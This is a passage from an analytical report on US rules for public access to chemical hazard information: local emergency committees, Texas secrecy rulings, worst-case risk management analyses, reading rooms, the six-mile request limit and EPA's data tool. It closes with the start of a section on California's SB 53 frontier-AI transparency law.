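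A resident who wants to know about stored chemicals still depends on the state commission and the local committee. EPA surveyed the state commissions in October 2021 and published the results in 2023 as the *National Survey of State Emergency Response Commissions*. About 4,010 local committees had existed in the Act's first decade. In the survey, the states counted 2,554 active committees and 635 inactive ones, and didn't know the status of another 601. A resident might therefore write to any of about 1,236 committees and get no answer.

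Some of the decline from 4,010 is harmless, since several states merged small committees into regional ones. But to count as "active", a committee needed to have done only one of several things in the past year, such as meeting regularly, running an exercise or providing tier II information on request. One state said it didn't have the resources to find out whether its committees were active.

It is unclear whether the share of inactive committees has risen. Researchers who surveyed 1,151 committees for EPA in 1994 found 21 percent inactive or defunct, mostly in rural and thinly populated counties. In the 2021 survey, about 17 percent of all committees were confirmed inactive, or 33 percent if those of unknown status are counted as inactive too. The surveys also differ in that the earlier one questioned the committees themselves, while the later one questioned the states that supervise them.

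The 2021 survey also found that 327 committees had no emergency plan, and the states couldn't say what plan another 451 had. The states mostly blamed a lack of staff and money. About 23 had no operating budget for the Act, and a few said they collected the inventories but lacked the resources to analyse them. One state said it was difficult to keep committees going when releases were so infrequent. Emergency planning in general has this problem, because years without an accident make the work look unnecessary to the volunteers and officials who do it.

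Companies file their inventories with state and local bodies, not with EPA, so the agency couldn't tell whether the communities with inactive committees had hazardous chemicals in them. Thirty-two states had no process for finding facilities that had never reported. Another state sent people to drive around looking for tanks and drums, and brought 120 new facilities into compliance. Only five states said they had ever taken enforcement action over a missing inventory.

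Very few people seem to ask for the information. In EPA's survey, eight states reported no public requests in 2020, eleven reported between one and five, four reported fewer than a hundred, and one reported 600. The other states gave no usable number, and the count leaves out requests made directly to local committees. But about 663,000 facilities filed inventories for that year in the states surveyed, so the public probably reads almost none of them. As with Britain's safety reports, low demand could mean that people don't care, or that they don't know they can ask. Only two states let people read the inventories on a state website.

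The most recent change to the inventories is a rule that EPA published in June 2026. It replaces 24 hazard categories with the 118 that employers already use in workplace safety data sheets, according to *EPA + OSHA* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Companies must use the new categories from January 2028. The change should mainly help professionals such as firefighters and planners by giving them more precise information, but residents may find 118 categories harder to follow than 24.

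### Texas closes the files

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town of West, Texas, set off an explosion of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that can also be used to make bombs. The explosion killed 15 people, including 12 firefighters and other first responders, and injured 160 more, according to WRVO (2014), a public radio station. The company had reported up to 270 tons of ammonium nitrate to the state. But the chemical isn't on the list of extremely hazardous substances, so the Act didn't require the local committee to plan for it. The town's mayor later said the explosion had shown "a lack of knowledge of where these chemicals are stored".

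About a year later, Texas made the information harder to get. After another ammonium nitrate fire, in Athens, Texas, the Dallas television station WFAA asked the Department of State Health Services for the facility's latest inventory. The department refused (WFAA, *Hazardous chemical lists no longer public record in Texas*, 2014). It cited a 22 May 2014 ruling by the office of the state attorney general, Greg Abbott, that the location, quantity and identity of certain chemicals were confidential because the information was likely to help someone build an explosive weapon. The ruling relied on a state homeland security law that King's *Point Austin* (2014) dates to 2003. Before the ruling, the state had for decades given inventories to anyone who asked, The Texas Tribune (2014) reported.

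Abbott, who was running for governor, defended the ruling as a "win-win". Residents could still write to a company under a separate state law and get an answer within ten days. He said they would know which companies to ask "if you drive around". When a reporter asked whether people could walk onto a company's property and demand the information, he first said "absolutely", then corrected himself and suggested a letter or an email.

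The concern about bombs was reasonable, since terrorists have used ammonium nitrate before and a statewide file would show them where to find it. But Abbott's alternative undermines the case for secrecy. He said that companies had to reply no matter "who you are or where you are", so a would-be bomber could write to them too. Someone planning a theft also has more reason than most residents to drive around and write to every likely site. The change therefore probably inconvenienced ordinary residents more than a determined attacker, although it made searching the whole state at once harder.

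The ten-day rule also doesn't cover every facility. The Texas Attorney General's ruling *OR2015-09229* (2015) noted that the chapter of state law on non-manufacturing facilities gives people no right to ask a company directly. That chapter would seem to cover a depot that stores and sells fertiliser, like the one in West, the town Abbott had used as his example of a place where residents could simply ask.

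The 2015 ruling concerned a request to the local committee in Wilson County for the latest inventory of every facility in its area. The attorney general's office, by then under Ken Paxton, told the committee to withhold anything that would reveal the facilities' specific locations and to release the rest. The 2014 refusal had been broader, also covering the quantities and identities of the chemicals. But a list of dangerous chemicals without locations is little help to a parent who wants to know whether any are stored near her child's school.

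The office acknowledged that the public had a legitimate interest in the information but said that state law didn't allow it to take that interest into account. European authorities, by contrast, have to weigh the public interest each time they refuse a request. The office decided the request under Texas law alone, citing a clause under which the federal Act does not preempt state law. It's debatable whether that clause was meant to let a state withhold what the same Act orders it to make available. A resident could try to test this by suing the state commission, but she would need a lawyer and a lot of patience.

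## United States: worst-case accident data and the limits on publishing it

Under the 1986 Act, a resident can request an inventory that shows roughly how much chlorine is at the bleach factory, but not how far the gas could travel or how many people live in its path. In the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, Congress required the most dangerous plants to report those facts in a risk management plan that the public can read.

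A 1996 EPA rule set out what a risk management plan must contain. Each plan summarises the plant's hazards, its serious accidents over the past five years, its prevention programme and its emergency arrangements. One part, the offsite consequence analysis (OCA), estimates how far a release would reach and how many people live within that distance. About 15,000 facilities filed plans, the first of which were due in June 1999.

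EPA's *Assessment of the Incentives Created by Public Disclosure* (2000) explains that the agency chose not to order specific new safety measures and relied partly on public access to the plans to make companies take reasonable precautions. For many facilities that already followed workplace-safety rules, the analysis and the public plan may have been the only significant new requirements. Limiting who could read the analysis therefore also weakened the safety rule.

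### One container of chlorine

Suppose the bleach factory keeps its 20,000 pounds of chlorine in ten one-ton containers. That is well over the rule's threshold for chlorine, 2,500 pounds, so it has to file a plan. The worst case assumes that the fullest single vessel empties, so the calculation starts with 2,000 pounds. For a toxic gas, the rule has the whole amount escape in ten minutes:

release rate = 2,000 pounds ÷ 10 minutes = 200 pounds per minute

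The rule also prescribes the weather to assume in the analysis. The Federal Register's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000), a proposed rule on access to the analyses, lists a wind speed of 1.5 metres per second and the most stable class of atmosphere, unless the plant has other data. These conditions are roughly those of a calm, clear night, when the gas mixes slowly with the air above it and stays concentrated near the ground.

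The factory then needs an endpoint, the concentration at which the calculation stops. For chlorine this is 0.0087 milligrams per litre of air, or about three parts per million. Nearly everyone could breathe that for up to an hour without lasting harm or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves. EPA's guidance has tables that convert a release rate into a distance to the endpoint. For 200 pounds of chlorine a minute, the distance is 3.0 miles over open country and 1.3 miles in a built-up or wooded area, where obstacles break up the cloud.

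Finally, the factory draws a circle with that radius and counts the residents inside it from census data. With an invented density of 500 people per square mile, the results would be:

- **Open country:** π × 3.0² ≈ 28 square miles, or about 14,000 people.
- **Built-up area:** π × 1.3² ≈ 5.3 square miles, or about 2,700 people.

No single release would reach everyone in the circle, because the circle covers every direction the wind might blow and the cloud would travel in only one. The analysis also leaves out how likely the accident is, so a plant with 14,000 people in range may be safer than one with 3,000. Companies also report alternative scenarios, which are smaller, more likely accidents such as a leaking pipe. For these, they can take into account equipment that would shut off the leak.

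The resident still learns that, at the prescribed wind speed, the gas would take about nine minutes to reach a house half a mile away. She would have time to go indoors and shut the windows, but probably not to get her family out of town. EPA says sheltering has become a preferred response for this reason, and concludes that protecting the public depends on preventing releases.

### How the analyses stayed off the internet

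EPA designed the plan as an electronic form, mostly tick boxes and numbers, that could feed one national database. Nearly all members of its advisory subcommittee recommended putting the plans online. The FBI and other law-enforcement and intelligence agencies objected that anyone in the world could then search for American facilities to attack without leaving a record. EPA agreed to post the plans without the OCA sections. But recent amendments to the Freedom of Information Act seemed likely to force the agency to release those sections electronically to anyone who asked, who could then post them online.

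The *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act*, which became law on 5 August 1999, exempted the worst-case accident analyses from freedom-of-information requests for a year. In that time, the president had to assess how much posting them online would increase the risk of terrorism and crime and how disclosure would encourage accident prevention, and then issue regulations on access. If the government missed the deadline, the ban on disclosure by officials would lapse.

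Congress deliberately left large gaps in the ban. It applies only to officials, emergency planners, their contractors and approved researchers. They may share the contents of an analysis in any form except the plan's own pages or EPA's database, so an official can tell a public meeting that a toxic cloud would travel three miles but can't hand out the page that gives the figure. A company may publish its own analysis freely, and about 1,000 facilities told EPA they had. The Act also exempts each plan's executive summary, which at the time had to briefly describe the possible consequences offsite.

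Most companies also had to hold one public meeting to discuss their plan and summarize the analysis. EPA's early impression was that very few people came, even when they were invited individually. Companies did better when they took the information to places people were already visiting, such as a shopping mall.

### What an attacker would learn

The president gave the first assessment to the Justice Department and the second to EPA. Both agencies finished in April 2000.

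The Department of Justice (2000) concluded that terrorists might well try to cause a chemical release in the foreseeable future. It warned that a searchable database would let them compare 15,000 plants and pick the one where a release would harm the most people. The department considered the most dangerous information to be the distance to endpoint (how far from the plant a release could cause serious injury), the population within that distance, and the nearby schools, hospitals and parks. It was less worried about the chemical, the quantity and the type of accident, and least worried about the safety equipment.

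It contained some evidence, though not much, that anyone would try this. Nobody had yet successfully attacked an American plant in this way, though police had foiled two plots by domestic groups in the previous two years. Armed forces and terrorists had caused releases abroad. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies put one wartime example, the 1995 Serbian attack on a fertiliser plant at Kutina in Croatia, on the cover of a later report. These cases show that an attacker can turn a plant into a weapon, but not that he needs published data to do it, since an army can find a fertiliser plant without it.

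Several commenters on the proposed access rule made a similar point, arguing that anyone could calculate much of the same information from public sources. The Justice Department replied that this took significant effort and know-how. But EPA said in its assessment that motivated and skilled people could do it "with relative ease", while the general public probably wouldn't. If so, secrecy would hamper residents more than a capable terrorist group, the kind of attacker the department feared most.

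The department's better argument was that one analysis is easy to reproduce, but ranking 15,000 plants takes a lot of work. This explains why Congress could let a company publish its own analysis and still keep the database offline. But an attacker needs only one target and could start with the plants near big cities. GAO, the audit office that works for Congress, reported in 2005 that 123 plants had worst cases in which more than a million people could be at risk. The trade magazine EHS Today cited an earlier EPA staff count of 125 such plants, and another 3,000 that each endangered 10,000 people. With so many dangerous plants to choose from, the lack of a ranking would slow an attacker down, but it's less clear that it would stop him.

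Anonymity is a stronger reason for caution. Anyone who asks a local committee for a file has to speak to someone who may remember them, and the department thought that criminals generally avoid such contact. If the files were online, a criminal could search them from abroad without anyone knowing.

One commenter said that by this logic the government should also hide baseball schedules and stadium seating capacities. The agencies answered that a consequence analysis also gives the area and the kinds of buildings affected, and that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, could itself be used as a weapon. This is a fair reply about how bad an attack could be, but it doesn't show whether keeping the data offline would prevent one.

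### What publicity might prevent

EPA started with past accidents. In the plans, 1,086 facilities reported 1,913 accidents from roughly mid-1994 to mid-1999. These accidents killed 33 people, injured about 8,300 and forced some 221,000 to evacuate or shelter. EPA concluded that public access to the analyses would probably reduce the number and severity of accidents significantly, though it couldn't say by how much.

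All 33 deaths were on site. EPA knew of only two recent accidents that had killed people offsite or contributed to their deaths. In one, in January 2000, ammonia leaked from an ice plant in Davie, Florida. Julio Lopez, a 70-year-old neighbour with heart disease and emphysema, collapsed about a block from his home as his son led him away. EPA believed this was the first time in the United States that exposure to a leaked toxic chemical, rather than an explosion, had contributed to an offsite death.

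EPA put the total cost of the reported accidents at about $3.25 billion. About 94 percent of this was property damage and lost production, and companies bore most of it. They therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent accidents even if no neighbour read their plans. EPA could answer that this reason had not been enough, since the number of accidents in the worst-affected industries stayed fairly constant over the period, even though most of those plants were already under federal workplace-safety rules. But EPA acknowledged that it couldn't tell how much those rules had achieved without knowing what would have happened under weaker ones.

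Since the analyses weren't yet public, EPA had no direct evidence of what publishing them would do. Its main evidence was that emissions reported to the TRI had fallen while industrial production rose 28 percent, though some of that fall may not have been real. EPA also found that facilities the press had named as the worst polluters had cut their emissions more than the rest. But journalists tend to pick plants with unusually high figures, which often fall anyway. EPA replied to this sort of criticism that even plants with fairly low emissions cut more if they had received bad press, which helps its case somewhat.

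The analogy also has a problem that better TRI data wouldn't fix. A company can lower its TRI figure by releasing less, but the worst-case distance depends mainly on the chemical and how much the largest vessel holds. Better training or maintenance wouldn't change that distance, even if they made an accident much less likely. Replacing one ten-ton tank with ten one-ton containers would greatly reduce it without removing any chlorine. Publicity about the distance might still have pushed companies to store less or switch to a safer chemical, but people would have needed the rest of the plan to judge whether the plant was well run.

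EPA's evidence on ease of access is more convincing. Local committees received a total of about 3,500 requests a year for chemical inventories, or about one per committee. The campaign group Environmental Defense ran a website, Scorecard, that ranked polluters and explained the health effects of their chemicals. It drew more than half a million page views a month. Viewing a page takes much less effort than writing a request, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in serious interest. Still, it suggests that a reading room would get few visitors.

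The agencies admitted that they didn't have the data to estimate how many deaths each approach might cause or prevent. They chose restriction because the danger from online posting would begin at once and one attack could be very large, while public pressure would take time to work. That is a reasonable argument against a searchable national database, but a weaker one for stopping residents from taking home a copy of the analysis for a nearby plant. The agencies did fear, though, that people would scan such copies and build the database themselves.

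### Ten plants a month

EPA and the Justice Department issued the final rule on 4 August 2000, a day before the deadline. They explained it in a Federal Register document with the same title as the proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000). The rule largely followed the Justice Department's ranking of the risks.

| Part of the analysis | Justice Department's view | Where the public can read it |
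| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to endpoint; people, schools, hospitals and parks within it; maps | Most useful for choosing a target | Reading rooms |
| Chemical, quantity, release rate, duration and type of accident | Less sensitive, but still an appreciable risk | Reading rooms, except the worst-case duration, which the rule allows online |
| Equipment that would limit the release | Least likely to help an attacker, or already public | Online |

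The rule also allows the wind speed, atmospheric stability and name of the computer model to be posted online. A resident could therefore look up online the weather the bleach factory had assumed, but not how far its chlorine would drift under those conditions.

For the rest she has to visit one of at least 50 federal reading rooms. EPA's fact sheet on the rule, *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (2000), describes the procedure. Some rooms keep the analyses on site, but for others she has to phone at least three days ahead. She shows photo identification, signs in and reads a paper copy. She can take handwritten notes but can't photocopy or remove the pages.

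Section 1400.3(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Public access to paper copies of off-site consequence analysis information* allows a visitor to see information on up to ten facilities "in a calendar month", anywhere in the country. Some accounts of the rule incorrectly give the limit as ten a year. Some commenters had asked for a lower limit, such as ten a year, but the agencies kept the monthly one. Of the counties with any of these facilities, 82 percent had ten or fewer, so one visit would usually cover the whole county.

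Visitors may also see the analyses for every plant in the district of the local committee where they live or work, and for any plant elsewhere whose worst-case or alternative release could reach into that district. They have to prove where they live or work, but these plants don't count towards their limit of ten. The agencies added this allowance to the final rule partly because commenters had warned that many local committees were inactive or short of money. A committee may also show people the local analyses itself, without checking identification, limiting the number or keeping records, but it doesn't have to.

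At ten plants a month, one person would need 125 years to copy the analyses of all 15,000 facilities. A hundred volunteers could finish in 15 months, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market lobby group, predicted in *Proposed EPA Rule Would Assist Terrorists* (2000) that activists would post the data online. The agencies couldn't apply the limit to organisations, because the Act promises access to "any member of the public". They expected handwritten notes to be slow to transcribe and less credible than government documents. They also decided against a national register of visitors. Staff at each room check only their own sign-in sheets, so the rule relies on visitors to certify truthfully that they haven't used up their allowance elsewhere.

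The chemical industry seemed content. After the public hearing, a representative of its main trade association told EHS Today, "We have no problems with the proposal". Critics thought it would be useless to most people near the plants. The agencies' main concession to those people was an address search. Anyone in the United States could enter the address of a home or school and learn whether it might fall within reach of at least one plant. The search didn't name the plant, but it told users how to find out. This is probably the most useful part of the rule for an ordinary household, because people can use it without already knowing of a plant.

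The rule encourages local officials to fill the gaps by telling people what the analyses contain, but many were afraid to. The Act punishes only wilful disclosure, with fines that can total $1 million a year, yet EPA found that some officials would not even obtain the analyses in case they disclosed something by accident. The final rule spells out what officials may say, which should have reduced this fear.

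The agencies gave little thought to people outside the United States. Their proposal defined a member of the public as someone located in the country, and a commenter objected that this excluded American citizens abroad. The agencies deleted the phrase and said they would consider reading rooms elsewhere if there was demand. But to read the files on ten plants of her choice, a visitor needs photo identification from a federal, state or local government agency. Read literally, that excludes a foreigner who has only her own country's passport, even if she travels to Washington.

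### After September 11

All of these limits were in place more than a year before the September 2001 attacks. EPA then went further than Congress had asked. It took the plan database off its website, although the online version held only sections that Congress had left unrestricted, including accident histories and prevention programmes. In 2004 it dropped the requirement to describe offsite consequences in the executive summary, even though the 1999 Act had expressly exempted that summary from the ban. Later disputes were over who could ask a plant for safety information and how close to it they had to live.

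The removals weakened the government's defence of the reading rooms. In 2000, some commenters said secrecy would breed complacency and prevent the public from judging whether EPA's programme worked. The government replied in the final rule, published in the Federal Register, that the rest of each plan was already online, and that accident histories and prevention programmes were a better guide to a company's safety practices than a worst-case distance. This was a good answer, but it depended on people being able to read those sections. The access regulations still refer to a plan database "available on the Internet".

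The government was slower to find out how well companies guarded the plants. The 1999 Act gave the attorney general a year to send Congress an interim report on the plants' vulnerability to attack, and three years to send the full version. The Justice Department missed the first deadline, in August 2000, according to *Public Still At Risk of Chemical Plant Attack* (2002) by the Center for Effective Government, a group that campaigned for open government. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued over the delay. According to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2002), the eventual interim report found that the plants investigators visited generally had safety and emergency measures that could limit the harm from an attack, but that their security was about the same as in most other industries.

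During the rulemaking, some commenters proposed that if the government restricted access to the analyses, it should also require companies to secure their sites or store less of the most dangerous chemicals. Either step would have made an attack harder or less deadly, regardless of what the attacker had read, and smaller stocks would also have made accidents less serious. The agencies replied that the 1999 Act dealt only with the distribution of information. The Congressional Research Service (2004) reported evidence that many chemical facilities might still lack adequate safeguards. It also noted that neither of the two federal laws requiring facilities to plan for accidental releases addressed terrorism.

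## United States: the six-mile limit on who may ask, 2017 to 2026

After EPA took the plan database offline, a resident near the bleach factory could see even the unrestricted parts of its risk management plan only by visiting a reading room, finding an official with access or filing a freedom-of-information request. The company didn't have to answer her. Since 2017, EPA has issued three rules and proposed a fourth on how people should get this information, and each defines a chemical plant's public differently.

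### Anyone, then nobody

In August 2013, less than four months after the explosion in West, Texas, President Obama ordered federal agencies to improve safety and security at chemical facilities. EPA published the resulting rule in January 2017, a week before he left office. According to EPA's latest proposal, *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), the rule let any member of the public ask a company for specified information about the hazards of its chemicals, and the company had 45 days to provide it. The company also had to keep a public notice, such as on its website or social media, explaining what people could request and how. It had to hold a public meeting within 90 days of a reportable accident.

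EPA said the information would help protect residents and emergency crews. It also cited two studies that, it said, had found that information about local chemical stocks helped communities allocate resources for emergencies and made nearby property markets more efficient. Bui and Mayer had found no similar effect of the TRI on house prices in Massachusetts.

Probably nobody ever received an answer under the 2017 rule. Most of its provisions never took effect, according to EPA's web page on the rule's history, *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026). In December 2019, during President Trump's first term, EPA rescinded the right to ask but kept the public meeting. It relied on the Justice Department's assessment from 2000 and said the 2017 rule had "underweighted security concerns". It worried mainly that a company's reply would put facts that might already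 be public separately in one place, where they could reveal a plant's weaknesses more clearly.

Building the searchable database that the Justice Department had feared would have been slow under the 2017 rule, because requesters had to write to companies one at a time and wait up to 45 days for each reply. The rule also didn't open up the offsite consequence analyses. Still, someone could have sent the requests under a false name, and the rule gave companies no grounds for refusing a stranger.

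### Six miles from the fence

EPA restored the duty to answer in March 2024, under President Biden, but only for people "residing, working, or spending significant time" within six miles of the plant's fence. Companies had to keep records for five years of who had asked, which partly addressed the concern about anonymous requests. They also had to offer the information in multiple languages.

A neighbour could ask for the names of the regulated chemicals, their safety data sheets, the plant's accident history, its emergency arrangements, its schedule of exercises and any safety recommendations the company had declined. If engineers found that the bleach factory met the standards in force when it was built but not current ones, and the company decided not to close the gap, the neighbour was entitled to see the recommendation and the company's reasons for rejecting it. Declined recommendations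 were probably the most useful item for putting pressure on a company, because managers had chosen to reject them and could reverse that decision.

EPA chose six miles because 90 percent of the worst-case distances for toxic releases fall within that radius. Some industry groups objected that the radius lacked justification. If every plant must have the same limit, the 90 percent figure is a fair reason to set it at about six miles, but a single limit fits many plants badly.

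In the worst case, gas from the bleach factory would travel 3.0 miles over open country. A circle with a six-mile radius has four times the area of one with a three-mile radius, so if people were spread evenly, about three-quarters of those entitled to ask would live beyond the reach of the gas.

At the most dangerous plants, the line leaves out people who are in range. An oil refinery in Philadelphia exploded in June 2019. Earthjustice's *Comments of Utah Physicians for a Healthy Environment, Air Alliance Houston* (2026), which the environmental law group filed with eleven other organisations, quotes a news report on the refinery's risk management plan. In the worst case, 143,262 pounds of hydrogen fluoride would have escaped in ten minutes. The toxic cloud could have travelled more than seven miles and affected over a million people. Had the six-mile rule applied, the people between six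 and seven miles away would have had no right to ask. They would have occupied roughly a quarter of a seven-mile circle:

(7² − 6²) ÷ 7² = 13 ÷ 49 ≈ 27 percent

A six-mile limit that covers 90 percent of distances may cover less than 90 percent of the people at risk, because the plants whose distances exceed the limit endanger the largest areas.

If EPA had given each plant its own radius, a company's refusal to answer someone would have hinted at how far its worst case extended, a fact the government keeps in reading rooms. The address search that EPA set up in 2000 doesn't reveal distances, so EPA could have extended the right to ask to anyone whose address the search flags. They would still have to find out which company to write to.

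The limit also excluded the people who had reacted most clearly to the TRI, since investors and journalists in other cities usually have no connection to the six-mile circle. It therefore helped residents protect themselves more than it helped the public put pressure on companies. A resident could presumably share what she learned, but an outsider would first have to find a willing resident.

### The tool that anyone could use

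The six-mile limit mattered less than it might have, because EPA made most of the same information available to everyone when it finalised the 2024 rule. Its Public Data Tool, a searchable website with a map, contained most of the data in the plans except the offsite consequence analyses. EPA had acknowledged that keeping the unrestricted data offline might break freedom-of-information law, which requires agencies to put a record online once people have requested it three times and are likely to request it again.

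The tool was available immediately, but companies had years to prepare for the new duties. Most of the compliance dates were still more than two years away when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again* (2026), a history of the rules by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. By then, the website was the main thing the 2024 changes had given the public in practice.

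The tool lasted about a year. Chernila and Pacenza (2026) describe its removal in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, written for the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and technologists that tracks changes to government environmental information. On 30 January 2025, a coalition of industry groups that included the Agricultural Retailers Association wrote to Lee Zeldin, the new head of EPA, asking him to shut the tool down immediately for security reasons. EPA announced in March that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and in April it took the tool offline. It could do this without changing any regulation, because none required the tool to exist.

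In April 2026, EPA released a database of the plans, without the consequence analyses, through its online freedom-of-information reading room, and Earthjustice used it to count accidents. Anyone who could work with a database, including a capable attacker, could therefore analyse every plant in the country, but ordinary residents no longer had a map where they could find their own street.

### The proposal of February 2026

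EPA now proposes to bring back a reduced version of the tool and drop the company's duty to answer. The proposed regulation replaces the wording about the owner and the six miles with "EPA shall provide through an online Public Data Sharing tool". The information would be nearly the same as under the 2024 rule, except for the declined recommendations. Companies would no longer have to document those, so neighbours would have no record to request.

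| Rule | Who can get the information | From whom | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Anyone who asks | The company, within 45 days | Most provisions never took effect |
| 2019 | Nobody has a right to an answer from the company, but it must hold a public meeting after a reportable accident | The company, at the meeting | Replaced in 2024 |
| 2024 | People who live, work or spend significant time within six miles | The company, within 45 days | Most compliance dates fall in 2027 or later |
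| 2024 Public Data Tool | Anyone online | EPA | Offline since April 2025 |
| 2026 proposal | Anyone online | EPA, with a search by county or facility name and no map | Not yet final |

A county search would not always be enough for people within six miles of a plant, although EPA says it would. A resident near a county line may live closest to a plant in the next county and would have to think of searching there. Without the map, they would also have to work out the distances themselves. But most counties with such plants had ten or fewer in 2000, so the list would usually be short.

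An attacker could work through the same lists, county by county, without showing identification or giving his name. Removing the map would slow him down but probably wouldn't stop him. The 2024 rule at least required each company to record who had asked for information.

The proposal also drops the duty to translate. EPA says translation could cost companies a significant amount without a matching benefit, and cites President Trump's March 2025 order making English the official language. The agency asks for comments on two compromises. Companies could translate only what people need in an immediate emergency, or use English plus the most common other language in the area. Either would keep some of the benefit for people who can't follow an English instruction to stay indoors.

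EPA is also considering two alternatives for the tool. It could keep the reduced tool running without writing it into the regulations, so a later administrator could remove it as easily as Zeldin did. Or it could abolish the tool permanently and return people to the reading rooms and information requests. EPA concedes that abolishing the tool might deprive emergency planners of critical information, and it describes the reading rooms as few and generally far from the communities at risk.

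The proposal drew about 31,000 comments before the comment period closed in May 2026, according to *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an August summary by the law firm Spencer Fane. The firm expected a final rule late in the year. On 24 September, Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the changes as proposed, and no final rule seems to have been issued by the start of December 2026. The six-mile rule therefore remains in the regulations, but the tool that served everyone else has no legal protection.

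### Attacks and accidents

The industry groups that opposed the 2024 provisions argued that easier access would help terrorists and hackers. EPA responded at the time by citing research on past attacks. In a 2021 paper, Matteo Iaiani and colleagues tried to compile a database of deliberate releases from industrial sites. According to EPA, they found 84 documented incidents in the chemical and petrochemical industries, and none outside transport and pipelines was a terrorist attack in North America after the 1970s. EPA also cited a 2018 study of physical and cyber attacks on the industry by Valeria Casson Moreno and colleagues.

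In the 2026 proposal, EPA gives security as its reason for removing the map but also says it "is not aware of any new data" linking the publication of sensitive plan data to more crime or deliberate releases. Chernila and Pacenza emphasize this admission and urge EPA either to restore the full tool or to produce evidence that restoring it would endanger more people than it helped.

The studies are weaker evidence for openness than they first appear. For most of the period without attacks, the public couldn't easily search the plans, and the full tool was online for only about a year. The record is therefore also consistent with secrecy having prevented attacks. A count of releases may also miss plots that police stopped, such as the two the Justice Department mentioned in 2000. The TRI is a better test, because it has named plants and their chemicals for decades. EPA says the TRI has shown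 that such information can be public without increasing security risks.

EPA also treats a lack of evidence as a reason to remove accident precautions but not limits on searching. One stated aim of the proposal is to remove burdens where no specific data show that they reduce accidents. By that standard, the limits on searching should go too, since EPA has no data showing that they reduce attacks. EPA could reply that one successful attack might be far worse than most accidents, so caution is justified even without such data. But the Philadelphia refinery shows that an accident could also endanger a million people, so the same reasoning would justify keeping precautions against accidents.

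Accidents are more common. Earthjustice counts 764,019 people who had to evacuate or take shelter because of accidents at these plants between 2004 and 2025. It also says that more than 177 million Americans, slightly over half the 2020 population, live in the worst-case zone of at least one plant. That figure, from a 2016 EPA analysis, shows how many people have a reason to want the information, not how likely any of them is to be hurt.

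### Cost and duplication

EPA estimates that the information duties would cost companies $12.8 million a year. Chernila and Pacenza divide this by the 11,510 registered facilities and get $1,112 each a year, which they call negligible beside the billions that some owners earn. That average also includes small firms and public bodies, but their savings don't look large either. EPA expects 590 small government bodies to save an average of $2,150 each over ten years from the entire proposal, including the parts unrelated to disclosure. The information duties account for only about 5 percent of the savings EPA predicts. Most of the savings come from changing a requirement for some plants to adopt safer technology.

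Opponents also said that residents could already get chemical information from their local emergency planning committee under the 1986 Act. EPA no longer finds this convincing, partly because states and localities have applied that law unevenly. Yet its proposal would send people to the same committees for anything the tool leaves out, even though many of them are inactive. EPA suggests that the tool could at least show which areas lack a working committee. That would help officials decide where to send money, but residents of those areas would still have nobody to ask for the missing information.

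The two sides disagree less about the tool than their language suggests. Earthjustice supports EPA's proposal to write the tool into the regulations, but it also wants EPA to restore the map and the full search, and companies to keep answering neighbours' requests.

### Whether the information helps people prepare

On preparedness, EPA relies on two reviews of research about telling people in advance what to do in a disaster. A 2020 review by Holly Carter and colleagues found that such information helps communities prepare. A 2025 preprint by Niki Boyce and colleagues found that any education before an incident improved people's knowledge and their intention to act, and that more intensive training produced a greater response.

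This is good evidence for leaflets, school lessons and drills, which reach people who weren't looking for them, but weaker evidence for a database that residents have to find and search. The 2024 rule required companies to announce that information was available, a small step towards reaching people who hadn't asked. The 2026 proposal would remove that requirement.

In March 2026, an explosion hit the Valero refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. Chernila and Pacenza write that the refinery's plan had been offline since the removals of April 2025, which left neighbours and first responders without essential information. This is plausible for the neighbours. First responders had other ways to get it, since state and local officials can have access to the plans. The comment also gives no example of anyone who looked for the plan and couldn't find it. EDGI keeps copies of plans in an online archive,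 though few people would think to look there during an emergency.

Even the full tool wouldn't have shown how far a release from the refinery could travel. It would have been most useful before an emergency, if neighbours had used it to learn which chemicals were there and how a warning would reach them. Earthjustice says some residents of Philadelphia and of Superior, Wisconsin, where a refinery exploded in 2018, learned of the danger only once an emergency was under way.

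### What the radius takes for granted

EPA could choose six miles because thousands of companies had already used its prescribed method to calculate how far their worst-case release would travel. The limit is crude, but anyone with the consequence analyses can work out how many people it wrongly leaves out, and EPA can move it if that number is too high.

Nobody can calculate a radius like this for a frontier AI model, so a legislator who limited the right to ask to people within a model's reach couldn't estimate how many people a given boundary would miss. Publishing to everyone removes the need for a boundary, but it makes the public dependent on whoever runs the website. EPA shut down its own site in April 2025 without changing any rule.

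## AI transparency laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish some documents on their own websites and send others to the state in confidence. Because anyone in the world can read the published documents, legislators didn't have to decide which people a frontier model could affect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

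California's law matters far beyond the state because many of the largest AI companies are based in California, as Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. The state and federal governments are best placed to bind those companies, and the federal government had largely declined to act. California is therefore in roughly the position of a country that hosts a dangerous plant near a border under the EU's Seveso Directive. The directive requires that country to inform the neighbouring government, but California has taken on no such duty.

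A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety audits and a means of shutting models down. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, calls the replacement bill "very light-touch". SB 53 sets no standards for what developers disclose and only requires them to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks.

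### Which companies and which harms

The California Legislature's AI transparency law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who trains such a model. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year is a large frontier developer. Most of the law's duties apply only to large frontier developers.

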